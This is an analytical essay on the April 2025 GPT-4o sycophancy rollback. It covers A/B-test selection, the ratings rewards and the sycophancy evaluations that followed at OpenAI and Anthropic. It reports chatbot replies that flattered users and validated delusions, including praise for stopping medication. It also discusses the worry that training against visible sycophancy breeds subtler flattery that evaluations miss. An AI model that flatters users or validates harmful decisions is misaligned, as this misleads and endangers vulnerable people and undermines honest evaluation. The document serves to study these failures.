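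Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and validated users in over-the-top language.

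The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both could be true if the discussion was outside the formal tests, but if the employees are right, the warning is much harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

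The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automatic evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is probably right, though the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. Outsiders don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. A remark that a model feels off is hard to weigh against a measured gain in daily use, especially when the company expects a subtle update, as OpenAI did.

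### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it on Friday. Complaints started almost immediately, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it mitigated much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, 28 April, it began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

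The earlier version, from late March and known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

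Public complaints stopped the more extreme version within days, but the milder one had been in use for about a month and became the default again. Since March, people had been writing to Altman about astonishing conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them as nobody else did. Such users are unlikely to report a fault whose effects they enjoy.

### How much the ratings contributed

In this episode, a set of changes that included a reward based on ratings altered a leading chatbot's manner enough for the public to notice within two days. How much of the change came from the ratings is not clear from the episode, and OpenAI has published neither the weight of the new reward nor a measurement of its share of the effect. OpenAI could have measured that share by training the same model again without the ratings reward and comparing the two.

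OpenAI's own explanations differ in emphasis. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, it blamed several changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams examining HH found that the cause was too much weight on exchanges users had liked. This is the strongest claim for the influence of ratings, but they report the conclusion of an internal inquiry without the data behind it.

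Some of the behaviour may have come from the system prompt rather than from training. The day after the prompt change, OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. The new prompt's success doesn't prove that the original prompt caused the behaviour, because instructions can also suppress a habit that a model learned in training.

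GG, the March version, was also sycophantic, which is a further reason for caution. OpenAI described the ratings reward as an addition in the April update, so that reward presumably can't explain GG's sycophancy. Ratings may have influenced GG in other ways, since OpenAI says that it generally teaches its models with them. The new reward probably strengthened an existing tendency, by an unknown amount.

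### Whether the behaviour was extreme

Flattery was not new in the April 2025 update, because earlier versions of GPT-4o already flattered users. Encouraging dangerous decisions might have been new, but OpenAI has not published how often the updated model or earlier versions did this. OpenAI's statement that the update was noticeably more sycophantic supports an increase in existing behavior, not the appearance of a new one.

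The evidence on the real goal is much stronger. Users preferred HH and came back to it more often, but OpenAI judged it worse for them and withdrew it. The company said HH validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This was a staff judgment rather than a drop in a measured score, but the staff had defined the goal and had a commercial reason to keep a popular version.

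The evidence of harm consists mostly of screenshots and users' reports. In the BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken describes a Reddit user who said they had stopped taking their medication and that ChatGPT had replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI declined to comment on the case. VentureBeat reproduced an example prompt, posted by an account known for criticizing AI, in which the writer claimed to have stopped medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the writer for taking control of their life. This exchange shows how the model would respond to a delusion, but not that it hurt anyone.

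If the screenshots are genuine, these responses meet the harm test. Many of the other examples don't meet it. Gerken also mentions a user who claimed to have steered a trolley into several animals to save a toaster. ChatGPT praised the user for prioritizing what mattered most to them.

The most serious cases cover a longer period than the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was a California teenager who began discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, before the update, and died in April. HH was in general use for only a few days, and GG was the default before and after it. We may learn a great deal about GPT-4o from these cases, but they are poor evidence about the ratings reward in one update.

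### Release gates as brake and selector

Staff can use a release gate to reject versions that fail some minimum standard, or to pick the best of several acceptable versions. OpenAI did both. It used evaluations of intelligence and safety to narrow the candidates to a handful, and HH then became the favourite because of how users behaved in the A/B test.

HH's training used thumbs ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also use them, along with users' choices between two responses. A model that has learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up will therefore tend to do well in such a test. The A/B test could show whether the training had made ChatGPT more popular, but not whether popularity was a good target. Meta's live test of chatbots trained on heart reactions had the same limitation, though a separate helpfulness score revealed part of the downside.

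Choosing the more popular version also adds optimization pressure. OpenAI hasn't published how many candidates reach each A/B test, but if there were ten, picking one would provide at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Five releases would provide at most about 17 bits, far fewer than the million or so in a large collection of ratings. But each candidate is a complete model with its own manner, so a single choice determines how the chatbot talks about every subject.

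Repeatedly choosing the candidate with the best A/B results could make a model much more flattering over several releases. Suppose flattery and A/B results are normally distributed among ten candidates, with a correlation of 0.5. The best A/B result will be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will be on average about 0.77 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. If engineers build each new batch of ten around the last winner and the spread stays the same, the fifth winner will be about 3.8 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate in the first batch. Only about one in 17,000 candidates drawn from the first batch's distribution would be that flattering.

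These assumptions favour a large shift. OpenAI has not said that it chose all five of its major GPT-4o updates this way, and the correlation would probably weaken once the flattery was obvious enough to annoy people. In April, though, selection and the new training reward both favoured the same behaviour.

Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, called sycophancy "the inevitable result" of shaping models' personalities with A/B tests. He is right that A/B tests that record only what users like give a developer no reason to hold back a popular version. But "inevitable" is too strong, because the developer can still refuse to release a version that fails another test.

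Average popularity can also hide strong objections. A new version may win an A/B test if 55% of users slightly prefer it, even if 5% find it repellent. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so that 5% would be 25 million people. Test participants also see only their own conversations. Praise that seems sincere in private may look absurd when screenshots show the chatbot calling many other users geniuses, which could be one reason the public reaction differed from the test.

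Rare harms are even harder to find this way. In a test of ten million messages, a dangerous response that occurs once in a million would appear about ten times, far too few to affect an average rating. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, and at that volume the same response would occur 2,500 times a day. Staff would need to search for it directly or write prompts likely to cause it.

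Even a direct test for sycophancy is less effective when a company tries many candidates. Suppose the test catches a bad version 80% of the time and engineers submit five bad versions. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If users like flattery, that version may then beat better ones in the A/B test.

A release check that compares each version only with the last has the same weakness as a KL penalty measured from the latest release. Comparing HH only with GG would have made GG the standard, even though it was already too sycophantic. A fixed limit avoids this problem, provided the company doesn't raise it whenever a popular candidate fails.

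### Sycophancy tests after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception, reliability and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against a model was only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) objected that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also noted that public datasets for measuring sycophancy already existed.

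OpenAI first published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower scores mean less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o version then in use, so it doesn't show how any of these models compares with HH.

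This was the kind of competing reward that the simulated-user experiments lacked, and the live results suggest that it worked outside the fixed test. But it also made the sycophancy measure a training target. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an online commentary on the release, argues that training against visible sycophancy teaches a model to flatter people unnoticed. It describes subtler flattery as a large improvement in the short term but more dangerous in the long term. OpenAI's figures can't rule out a shift to subtler flattery, because flattery that the scoring method missed would look like progress in both tests.

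Commercial pressure also returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Staff who must meet such a target have a reason to prefer warmer candidate models even if nobody changes the training reward.

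OpenAI later began testing for emotional reliance, which takes longer to develop than a flattering reply. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation for this in October 2025, when the company updated the default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company was running long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out unsafe responses. The new model did slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also looked for such responses in live experiments before release and found no increase. A/B tests can help stop a harmful release in this way if staff examine what the model wrote as well as how much people liked it.

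OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results on emotional reliance for users under 18 than the previous model had. It also describes evaluations that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it widely. The company introduced these evaluations because of the model's hacking abilities, so they are not evidence that its checks for flattery have become stricter.

Anthropic's sycophancy results depend heavily on the choice of test. The company began testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before Claude's first public release, and *Protecting well-being of users* describes two of its methods. In simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Opus 4.1. In the other test, each model continued older, real conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately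 in 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected conversations that clearly needed correcting, so the low figures are hard to interpret on their own, but the models still differed widely.

Anthropic attributes these differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, but reduced this tendency in Opus because testing showed that users could find it excessive. Opus would easily have passed a release check based on the simulated conversations, but might have failed one based on the real conversations.

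### How developers now use feedback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. But users can stay satisfied while they hold a false belief or enjoy depending on the model. The company has not explained publicly how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much ratings count in the reward for its current models. The GPT-5.5 Instant card says only that the training data include information that users provide or generate, which could mean ratings, conversations or both.

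Anthropic's public statements are similarly broad. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 lists data from users who had opted in among the training sources. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic rewards Claude using both human preferences and data it generates from its own view of Claude's ideal character. It doesn't say whether those preferences include thumbs ratings from the public.

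Both companies also use feedback to build tests. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as inaccurate. Anthropic built the harder of its sycophancy tests from conversations that people had shared through its feedback button. A thumbs-up from a flattered user does no harm in these tests, because it only supplies a conversation for someone else to judge. The tests still have selection bias, because they cover only problems in conversations that people chose to share.

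Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a full cycle of this kind. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

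Anthropic staff created fictional relationship problems for training, based on the common forms of pushback. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles, so this part of the reward didn't depend on users' approval. In tests on real shared conversations, the resulting model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on relationship questions half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of personal guidance. Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.
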